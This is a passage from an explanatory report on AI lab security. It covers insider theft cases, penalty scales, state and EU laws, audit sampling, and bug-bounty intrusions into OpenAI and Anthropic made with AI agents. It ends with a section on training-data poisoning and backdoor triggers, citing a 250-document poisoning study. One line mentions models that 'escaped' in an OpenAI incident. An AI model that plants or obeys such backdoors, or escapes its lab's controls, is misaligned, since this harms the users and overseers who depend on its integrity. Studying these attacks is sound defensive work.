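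In January 2005 investigators concluded that the disks had never existed, although staff had made bar-code labels for them and entered them in the inventory. The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost about $120 million, while the federal agency that oversees it estimated up to $370 million. Staff attacked the director on an anonymous blog, many of them angry that he had treated thousands of careful people as suspects. He left that May. Retirements also rose, though uncertainty about the laboratory's management contract and pensions was another reason to leave.

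An AI lab's inventory of checkpoints could contain the same kind of error, for instance if software registers a file and the save then fails. The lab should check for such errors before it accuses anyone.

### Linwei Ding's year of copying

The AI case that has gone furthest through the courts is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, evidence at trial showed that he uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages contained know-how about Google's AI chips and data centre software rather than model weights. Over the same period he was in talks with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

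Ding had signed a code of conduct when he joined Google. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade* alleges that he got the files past Google's data loss prevention systems by changing their format. It also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. According to the indictment, Google first questioned him in December 2023, more than 18 months after the copying began.

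In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding, when he did the copying, knew or intended that it would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the ruling on the espionage counts.

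Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, so the sentence was harsher than usual. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the publicity and the loss of his career would be enough to deter others. Chhabria disagreed, citing deterrence and the seriousness of the offence. An engineer considering a similar theft would also see that the copying went undetected for a year and that the sentence came more than four years after the first upload.

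Sentences in other cases have been longer. An engineer who pleaded guilty after transferring more than 3,600 files from a developer of missile-detection technology was sentenced to 46 months, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project, was sentenced to 18 months, according to the department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail For Trade Secret*. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence.

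The US government has also tried to reduce the gain from such thefts. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding, including his start-up and an incubator that had bought shares in it, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). An investor who fears sanctions may pay less for a stolen secret, which lowers g. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and denied that the country's AI achievements had anything to do with stolen trade secrets.

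### Li, Alfozan and Aschenbrenner

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files, including material on its Grok models, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Within about a week a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. The order was not a finding that he had stolen anything, but a civil court had imposed a serious restriction far sooner than a criminal court could have.

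A month after suing Li, xAI also sued OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the OpenAI suit for good in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation during his recruitment. OpenAI says that Li never worked there. The ruling did not decide whether Li copied files for himself, and there appears to be no reported verdict on xAI's claim against him.

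On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a small recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room. Nine days later, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of illegally intercepting conversations. OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

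Prosecutors at first stressed possible foreign links, alleging that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan, The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports. The court held him without bail. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November they said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

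If the allegations are true, the prospect of prison didn't deter him, and he was quickly identified from records. The complaint relies on questions he asked a workplace search tool about where executives met, chatbot prompts from his wife's account, and security footage from near the room. But if the recordings do include dozens of meetings, the company may have failed to detect earlier recordings.

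Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 involved no criminal charge, and the two sides disagree about the reason for it. Press reports at the time said the company accused him of leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. He also said that human resources staff had warned him about his memo to the board on foreign espionage, and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him rather than warning him again.

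OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, including his account of the 2023 intrusion, which it said it had dealt with before he joined. No court has tested either side's account, and colleagues could not easily do so themselves. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, some of them may have kept their own worries to themselves after seeing a man who had warned the board about security lose his job under a confidentiality rule.

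### Penalties in steps

Dismissal and prosecution are too severe for most breaches, so a lab needs smaller penalties that managers will be willing to use. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the arrangements that lasted usually imposed a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. The proposed scale below follows the same pattern for rules about weights.

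| Conduct | Response |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake, reported promptly | No penalty; the lab fixes the tool or rule that invited it |
| Careless breach, or the same mistake again | Access to raw weights stops until the person repeats the drill |
| Deliberate shortcut | Written warning and several months without raw access |
| Hiding a breach, lending credentials or switching off a log | Dismissal, unless there is a strong explanation |
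| Taking weights or secrets for oneself or an outsider | Immediate loss of all access, dismissal, a civil suit and a report to the police |

Revoking access is a useful first penalty because a lab can do it within minutes and reverse it if the accusation proves wrong. It also protects the weights during an investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged three Silicon Valley engineers and alleges that one of them, Samaneh Ghandali, sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. Google reportedly detected her activity and revoked her access before any prosecution.

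The scale also has to apply to senior people, or everyone else will revise their estimate of p.

### Why punishment can produce silence

Critics of sanctions object mainly that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and the same arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose an engineer has saved a checkpoint to the wrong disk, and the lab has a probability q of finding it without help. If the ordinary penalty is F, staying silent carries an expected penalty of q × F. An engineer who considers only penalties will report the mistake if the penalty for self-reported mistakes is smaller than q × F. If q is 10 per cent, that penalty must be less than a tenth of the ordinary one.

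Many people would report a problem out of conscience, even if doing so hurt them. But a lab is much worse off when the others stay silent, because a stray checkpoint reported within an hour is much less dangerous than one left on an open disk for a year.

Aviation's approach is "just culture", which a 2014 European Union regulation defines as a culture that doesn't punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The psychologist James Reason popularised the test of whether a similarly trained person in the same situation could easily have made the same error. If so, punishing the individual will do little to prevent the next one.

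American pilots can report incidents confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. The regulator can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. It is important that NASA receives the reports, because pilots may not want to confess to the regulator, which can take away their licences.

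Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001 and made it an offence not to report incidents. Reports at its air navigation service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase almost certainly came from controllers reporting more of what happened rather than from flying becoming more dangerous, which means the old figures had left out most incidents. A lab that adopts a similar policy should expect the number of reported security mistakes to rise, and should tell its board so beforehand.

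The comparison is imperfect because pilots rarely intend to crash, while some people who remove weights intend to steal them. A thief could try to claim protection by reporting a "mistake" just before the lab finds it. To prevent this, a lab can protect only errors whose reports match the logs, and exclude anyone who gave files to an outsider or tried to hide what they did. Some cases will still be borderline, such as an engineer who skips approval during an outage to keep a training run going. A panel that includes other researchers would probably judge these cases more credibly than the security team alone.

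### When the rule-breaker is warning about the lab

Security rules are easy to use against critics because almost any useful warning about a lab's security contains confidential details. A lab that records more of its staff's work can also more easily find out who spoke to a board member or a journalist, or search a critic's history for a minor breach.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, alleging retaliation. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*, he claims that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present findings on Grok's safety and bias. His complaint concerns the model's safeguards, not the protection of its weights, and no court has ruled on it. Still, an engineer who found an unprotected store of checkpoints would also have to decide whether it was safe to speak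 up.

American law partly protects people who report poor security. A 2016 federal statute shields them from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. But poor security at a lab may not break any law, so the statute may not cover a report about it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. It forbids large AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protected employees are those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to find an unsecured data store might not qualify.

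Employees who talk to outsiders also risk having their messages sought by subpoena. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for SB 53, said that OpenAI used a subpoena in its litigation with Elon Musk to demand his private messages with former OpenAI employees and others. He regards the subpoena as intimidation. Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk* reports that Encode AI objected and handed nothing over.

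In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after those routes had failed. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets in the meantime.

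A lab could build similar protection into its disciplinary procedure. If someone who has raised a concern is later accused of a security breach, people outside that person's chain of command should decide the case and compare the penalty with what others received for the same breach. Investigators should need written approval to search access logs for a whistleblower's contacts. The lab can still punish theft, because an engineer can show a regulator that a store of checkpoints is open by giving its location and settings, without copying the weights.

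## Legal duties, and checks that practice matches the rule

A lab can discipline an engineer who breaks its rule on checkpoints, but if managers neglect the rule, someone outside the company has to find out and have the power to act. Laws can give outsiders that power, and they can learn of the neglect through audits, attack exercises and incident reports. By December 2026, AI developers had more legal duties than two years earlier, but few of these required a specific level of security for model weights, and outsiders still rarely tested whether a lab's practice matched its documents.

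### Why other industries stopped taking firms at their word

A 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues compared how US overseers get private firms to protect reactors, chemical plants, power grids, health records and classified files. They concluded that a working security regime has four parts: an overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify that firms meet them; and a way to enforce them. Where one part was weak, fewer firms complied and security had more gaps.

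When an overseer lacks authority, companies may follow its standards only in part, as happened in the electricity industry. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up a council to write reliability standards. The standards were voluntary, and some utilities did not follow them fully. Since utilities share electricity, one careless company could endanger the others. After an even larger blackout in 2003, the council asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress let it penalise companies that broke the standards.

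An overseer also needs enough staff. The federal office that enforces HIPAA, the health-privacy law, is responsible for more than a million organisations. Its investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. Sixty investigators would be plenty for a dozen frontier labs, if the agency could hire people who understand training clusters. Expertise also goes out of date. By 2020 the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The legal authority for its chemical-plant security programme expired in 2023, and the department could no longer enforce it.

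The most useful evidence for AI labs is about checking whether organisations follow the rules. In HIPAA's early years the government relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread failures, and many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon also let contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information vouch for their own compliance, until auditors visited a sample of them in 2019. The auditors found that some had no multifactor authentication and others managed known software flaws badly. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

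Neither case shows that the organisations lied. Smaller health-care providers told government reviewers that they found the required risk assessments hard to complete, and a company can sincerely believe that a control is in place when it has set it up wrongly. This makes self-attestation less reliable, because the person signing may honestly believe a statement that is false.

Outside checks can fail as well. When researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards, some of the tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. A regime that certifies AI labs would have to test the checks it relies on.

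Enforcement usually begins with a plan to fix the problem and a deadline. Overseers reserve fines for serious or repeated violations, and they can also withdraw something the firm needs. A nuclear operator can't run a reactor without a licence, but a contractor that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can take other work instead. Overseers also use publicity. The health department, for example, lists every breach affecting more than 500 people on a public website that critics call the "wall of shame".

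Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated firms are. They also interviewed few current employees of AI labs. They have good evidence that firms comply less than they report when nobody checks, but much weaker evidence on whether compliance stops attackers. Audits that find gaps also don't show that auditing leads firms to close them.

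### What binds AI developers in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January, was the first American state law written for frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

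The duty to comply lets the state enforce a company's own security promises, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A lab that promises SL4 and achieves only SL3 is therefore in breach, even if its security is better than that of a lab that promised modest protection and provided it. The law also doesn't define "unreleased". The word most plausibly means weights that the company has not published, which would include those of a model sold through an interface, but a lawyer could argue that it covers only models not yet on the market.

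Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy service copied a model and quietly ran it for its own research, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause, even though RAND's highest security levels are meant to prevent this kind of theft. Developers have 15 days to report qualifying incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reports are confidential, but the state will publish anonymised totals each year starting in 2027.

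An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), the $1 million limit applies to each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the state's Attorney General enforces the law and that penalties depend on how serious the violation is.

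New York's RAISE Act went through similar changes. The version the legislature first passed would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The technology industry objected, and the version Governor Kathy Hochul approved in December 2025 was less demanding, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act has the same clause on unreleased weights as California's law. The act also follows California's definitions closely, so it probably doesn't cover a theft that injures nobody.

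New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The text on the New York State Senate website includes a section on rulemaking, which may let the state add detail without passing a new law. The act does not cover companies that only host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud company may hold full copies of a lab's weights in its data centres, but the act makes only the lab responsible for them.

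Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for audits, which begin in 2028. A developer that published a weak framework in January 2026 could therefore go two years before any of the three states required an auditor to review it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the duty. Companies that sign it agree to define which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside criminals. They also agree to keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and to set up alerts for copying to unmanaged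 devices. They may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

The code also deals with theft better than the American laws do. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. Most of the leading Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act another way.

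The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent out information requests that month. Such requests may reveal more than a published framework does, because the Commission can ask for unpublished documents and fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. It can also evaluate a model itself or order a developer to take corrective measures.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord provides for outside auditing, which SB 53 does not require, but nobody can compel a company to have the audit or to include weight security in it.

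| Text | Status in December 2026 | Duty that bears on weights | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since August | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
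| White House accord | Signed in September | Internal controls and an external auditor | None |

No developer appears to have been penalised for poor weight security under any of these laws. NDTV reports that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident drew scrutiny from local, state and federal officials, including the White House. Such scrutiny harms a company much less than losing a licence would.

The fines matter less than their size suggests. In the invented Gordon-Loeb example, raising security spending to the level that is best for everyone would leave the lab $468 million worse off, so only an expected fine above that amount would change its decision. California would need to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach that sum. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of 20 billion up to 600 million, but that would be enough only if the lab put the chance of paying it above 78 per cent.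 No law on this list requires the larger budget. These laws probably influence labs mainly by making false or careless public statements riskier.

### Five ways to check one rule

Suppose a lab requires two people to approve every reading of its frontier weights. The easiest check is a document review, in which an auditor reads the rule, compares it with the list of approvers and looks for cases the rule leaves out, such as compressed copies of the weights. This review can show that the lab has stated the rule clearly, but not that any software enforces it.

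In control testing, the auditor goes further and asks an engineer to try opening a checkpoint with only one approval, to see whether the system refuses. The auditor can then pick 50 reads at random from the storage system's log and check that each had two genuine approvals. The log should come straight from the storage system, because a list the lab prepared may omit reads that bypassed the approval software.

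An auditor rarely has time to test everything, so the result depends on how many controls the lab lacks. RAND's set for SL3 has 262. If N controls exist, m are missing and the auditor tests n at random, the chance of finding at least one missing control is

1 − C(N−m, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 26 of the 262 missing, testing 20 finds at least one about 89 per cent of the time. With a single control missing, the chance is 20/262, or 7.6 per cent.

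| Controls tested, out of 262 | 26 missing | 5 missing | 1 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 33% | 7.6% |
| 60 | 99.9% | 73% | 23% |
| 131 | Nearly 100% | 97% | 50% |

Testing a small random sample of controls is likely to reveal that a lab has neglected a tenth of them, but would probably miss a single important gap. A clean result also doesn't rule out many gaps, since a lab with 35 controls missing would still pass all 20 tests about one time in 20.

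These figures assume that every test gives the right answer. If a test detects a missing control only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of finding a single missing control falls from 7.6 to 6.1 per cent. An auditor can do much better by targeting the controls that matter most. If 40 of the controls stand directly between an attacker and the weights, and the auditor tests 20 of those, the chance of finding a missing control among the 40 is 50 per cent. But an auditor who always draws from the same 40 teaches the lab to neglect the other 222, so some of the sample should still be chosen at random.

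Attack exercises test the controls together. The lab hires skilled people to try to get a dummy checkpoint out by any route, because a thief could combine weaknesses that tests of individual controls would miss. A failed attack is only weak evidence that no route exists. If attackers of a given skill would succeed one time in five, there is a 51 per cent chance that three independent exercises would all fail. It would take 14 exercises to bring the chance of them all failing below 5 per cent. Labs should therefore ask the attackers which obstacles they met and how long each one delayed them, which is useful even when the attack fails.

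Incident reports help an overseer decide where to look. The US nuclear regulator, for example, collects performance data and reports of security events from plants, and concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious events. Reports miss whatever the company failed to notice. In OpenAI's July incident, the company did not know for days that its models had escaped. Companies will also soon report fewer incidents if a regulator treats a long list as proof of bad security.

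Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab for weeks or months. They can see what an annual visit would miss, such as a manager waiving the two-person rule in the week before a launch, or researchers waiting for the approved storage to come back after an outage. This makes them the best source of evidence on whether a rule has become a norm. But they depend on the company for access, may come to like the people they are judging, and can usually publish only what their contract allows. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors are an early trial, though Apollo Research's published questions don't cover the rules on weights.

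### What outsiders found in 2026

Two small companies provided the year's most concrete outside evidence by breaking in under bug bounty programmes, in which a firm invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays them for what they report.

In July three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal systems through software that an outside supplier ran for OpenAI's public discussion forum. They took over some employees' accounts and reached the company's monorepo, where they proposed a harmless change to a document as proof. They then reported what they had found. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. The researchers did much of the technical work with a version of Claude that has fewer cyber restrictions and that Anthropic offers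 only to approved security researchers. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the attack took less than 72 hours and cost under $3,000 in AI use.

Accounts differ on how much they saw. According to Tom's Hardware, they claim to have stopped without studying or downloading OpenAI's source code. 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that they read files in the monorepo and stopped when they realised the material might be sensitive. OpenAI described the access as "limited" reading of information about its private code and of changes to that code.

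The value of what the researchers reached is also disputed. People familiar with the monorepo told the Journal that it holds the algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models fast and efficient, but OpenAI told Reuters that it does not contain critical details of the models. Both sides agree that the weights are stored elsewhere. OpenAI thanked the researchers and says it has taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Its president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that the company's own security review had found several serious problems, which he said it had fixed.

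In the autumn, researchers at Cathedral, the start-up that OpenAI later hired for its security sprint, spent several days trying to break into Anthropic directly and failed. They then set AI agents to work on the ordinary business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about the company's most advanced models.

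Anthropic replied that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems and had not reached source code or weights, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The Russian edition of Inc. adds that Anthropic took the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Anthropic also said Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

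Both companies have a financial interest in how the findings are presented. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, and a frightening report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have handled outside software much better, though he said such software was a problem for every company.

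Infobae concludes that each lab guards its models closely but runs the rest of its business on the same office software as any other company. The point about office software fits the evidence well. The claim about models is harder to support, because neither group seems to have tried to take weights. Hacktron stopped once it had its proof, and Cathedral's agents were in business systems. The intrusions therefore show that both labs were protecting some of their know-how poorly, but not how well the controls on weights would hold. Three skilled people with a small budget are also a far weaker attacker than the states that RAND's highest security levels are meant to stop.

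An audit limited to the systems that store weights would have missed both routes. An auditor would first need to list every supplier whose software connects to employees' accounts, then test what someone could reach after taking over each one. The labs could also pay more for such findings. A $6,500 reward is small for a route into a company's main code store, though OpenAI has since raised its maximum.

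The public learned of both intrusions from newspapers and the intruders, nearly eight weeks later in Hacktron's case. On the known facts, SB 53 did not require either company to report them to the state, because nobody was hurt and no weights were involved.

### Should the state require more?

The case for mandates is that labs leave harm to outsiders out of their security budgets and fear spending on security before their competitors do. A binding rule reduces that fear because every competitor bears a similar cost. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this reasoning, though a company that already does most of what a law requires may also be glad that its rivals have to pay to comply.

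Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should go further than California's. The campaign group wants a duty to have reasonable safeguards, so that the government could act against a company whose security and framework are both poor. It also wants agencies to be able to set and update standards. Under SB 53, a state agency recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature has to pass them. In November 2025 the group cited the RAISE Act as a better model, but New York then replaced that text with one closer to California's, which suggests that strong duties are hard to get through a legislature.

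Opponents of mandates worry about cost and about foreign competitors that don't face the same rules. The worry about cost is justified, because security work has already delayed training runs at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mitch and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier AI, unlike nuclear power, has little history of security failures causing large-scale harm. Lawmakers would therefore have to act on a judgement about future danger, and people who think the danger is small can reasonably object to paying for protection against it now.

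A more practical concern is that rules can become outdated. The chemical guidance went unrevised for a decade, and a delay that long would be disastrous in AI, where agents became a major security problem within about a year. An agency can reduce this risk by specifying the result and letting each lab choose its method. But then it needs experts who can judge whether a lab's method works, and it must compete for them with labs that pay very well.

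Security rules can also keep small companies out of a market. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees say the Pentagon's requirements deter them from defence work. SB 53's main duties pose little risk of this, because they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. One of RAND's proposals poses more risk, because its middle tier requires yearly audits for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, would fall into that tier, and many small companies could now afford to train a similar model. Raising the tier's lower threshold would mostly solve this problem.

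RAND sets out four options. None of them exists yet for AI in the form the researchers describe, so the ratings in the table are their judgements.

| Option | Expected security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
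| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Lightest |

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce. Labs with the most capable models would submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and undergo attack exercises run by government specialists. The regulator could halt training at a lab that repeatedly failed. In RAND's illustration, fines for a critical violation begin at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day until the lab fixes the problem, with the total capped at about 2 per cent of the lab's revenue. A lab with revenue of $20 billion would reach that limit after 78 days. Daily fines suit security well because a busy lab is most tempted to delay, and the fines make delay expensive.

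Authorisation for federal use would work through government purchasing. A lab would need an outside assessment and a renewable permit before agencies could use its models, with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. The White House could set this up without a new law. But in RAND's illustration, models that handle law-enforcement data need security equivalent to SL4, and models that handle Top Secret material need SL5. If the leaked assessments are right, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has got past SL3. The government would have to lower its standard, wait for labs to meet it, or do without the best models where it most wants them. It would probably grant waivers, and waivers tend to accumulate.

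In the industry-led option, a consortium of labs would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Its members would understand the technology, and engineers may respect rules that their peers wrote. But the consortium would have little to withhold from labs that broke the rules. The payment card industry can enforce its own standard because shops need to accept cards. Similarly, medical journals could insist on trial registration because researchers needed to publish. A lab that lost its certificate could keep training and selling models unless customers, insurers or cloud companies refused to deal with it.

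The last option leaves labs free to choose their own security but gives them help they can't easily get elsewhere, such as intelligence about attackers, staff vetting, and simulated attacks by government teams. It could begin soon and would be useful alongside any of the other three. Its main drawback is that the labs that most need the help could decline it.

Legislators could also take a smaller step than creating any of these regimes and require developers to report every known theft of frontier weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. New York's legislature passed such a clause before the amendments, and signatories of the European code already have five days to report a theft. The duty would add very little work for careful companies, because a lab with no thefts would have nothing to file.

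## Training data: what carries over from weights and what does not

A law requiring developers to report every theft of frontier weights would still let them keep quiet about a stolen training set. Labs have also designed much of their security around weights, which are a few huge files that the lab makes itself and rarely changes once training ends. Training data comes from many outside sources and changes constantly, and far more people handle it. Some practices that protect weights therefore need adapting for training data, and others hardly help.

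### Why data is harder to guard

A training set may combine web pages, licensed books, code, contractors' answers and simulated tasks. These arrive in different formats, and teams make new copies when they clean, filter and merge them. A lab can set its training software to save every checkpoint in one approved store, but no single program brings in all its data.

More staff also need to see the training data than the weights. Most researchers can work with a model through an interface, without access to the raw weights. There is no good substitute for access to the data, because reading it is often the quickest way to find out why a model behaves oddly.

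Egress limits also protect training data less than they protect weights, because a valuable dataset can be small. A set of 20,000 expert-written tasks, at 50 kilobytes each, takes up one gigabyte. At one megabyte a second, a thief could copy it in 17 minutes, compared with 23 days for the two-terabyte checkpoint.

In 2026, Meta had a problem with wide internal access that involved no break-in. In April it introduced the Model Capability Initiative, which collected detailed records of employees' activity at work to improve its AI systems (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project*, 2026). *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the company paused the programme in June after letting its whole workforce see sensitive data.

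### Secret, unaltered and traceable

A lab has three separate aims in protecting data. Secrecy means only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered it without permission. Provenance means the lab can show where the data came from, on what terms, and what has happened to it since.

Different kinds of training data need different protection. An online encyclopaedia is public, but the lab needs to know that nobody has planted anything in its copy. An expert's guide to grading a model's answers also needs to be kept secret, because a rival could train on it. For a company's old emails, provenance may matter most, since the people who wrote them probably never agreed to have them used to train an AI model.

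Rules for weights, including RAND's five levels, mostly protect secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity has no equivalent framework and that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce the necessary work. They also show how integrity can depend on secrecy. In their hypothetical attack, spies break into a lab to study how it filters its data, then fill public code repositories with harmful examples designed to pass the filters, which compromises the integrity of the lab's next model.

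### What 250 documents can do

Attackers poison data by adding examples that teach a model something its developer didn't intend. They may aim for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in earlier studies that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents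 through the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

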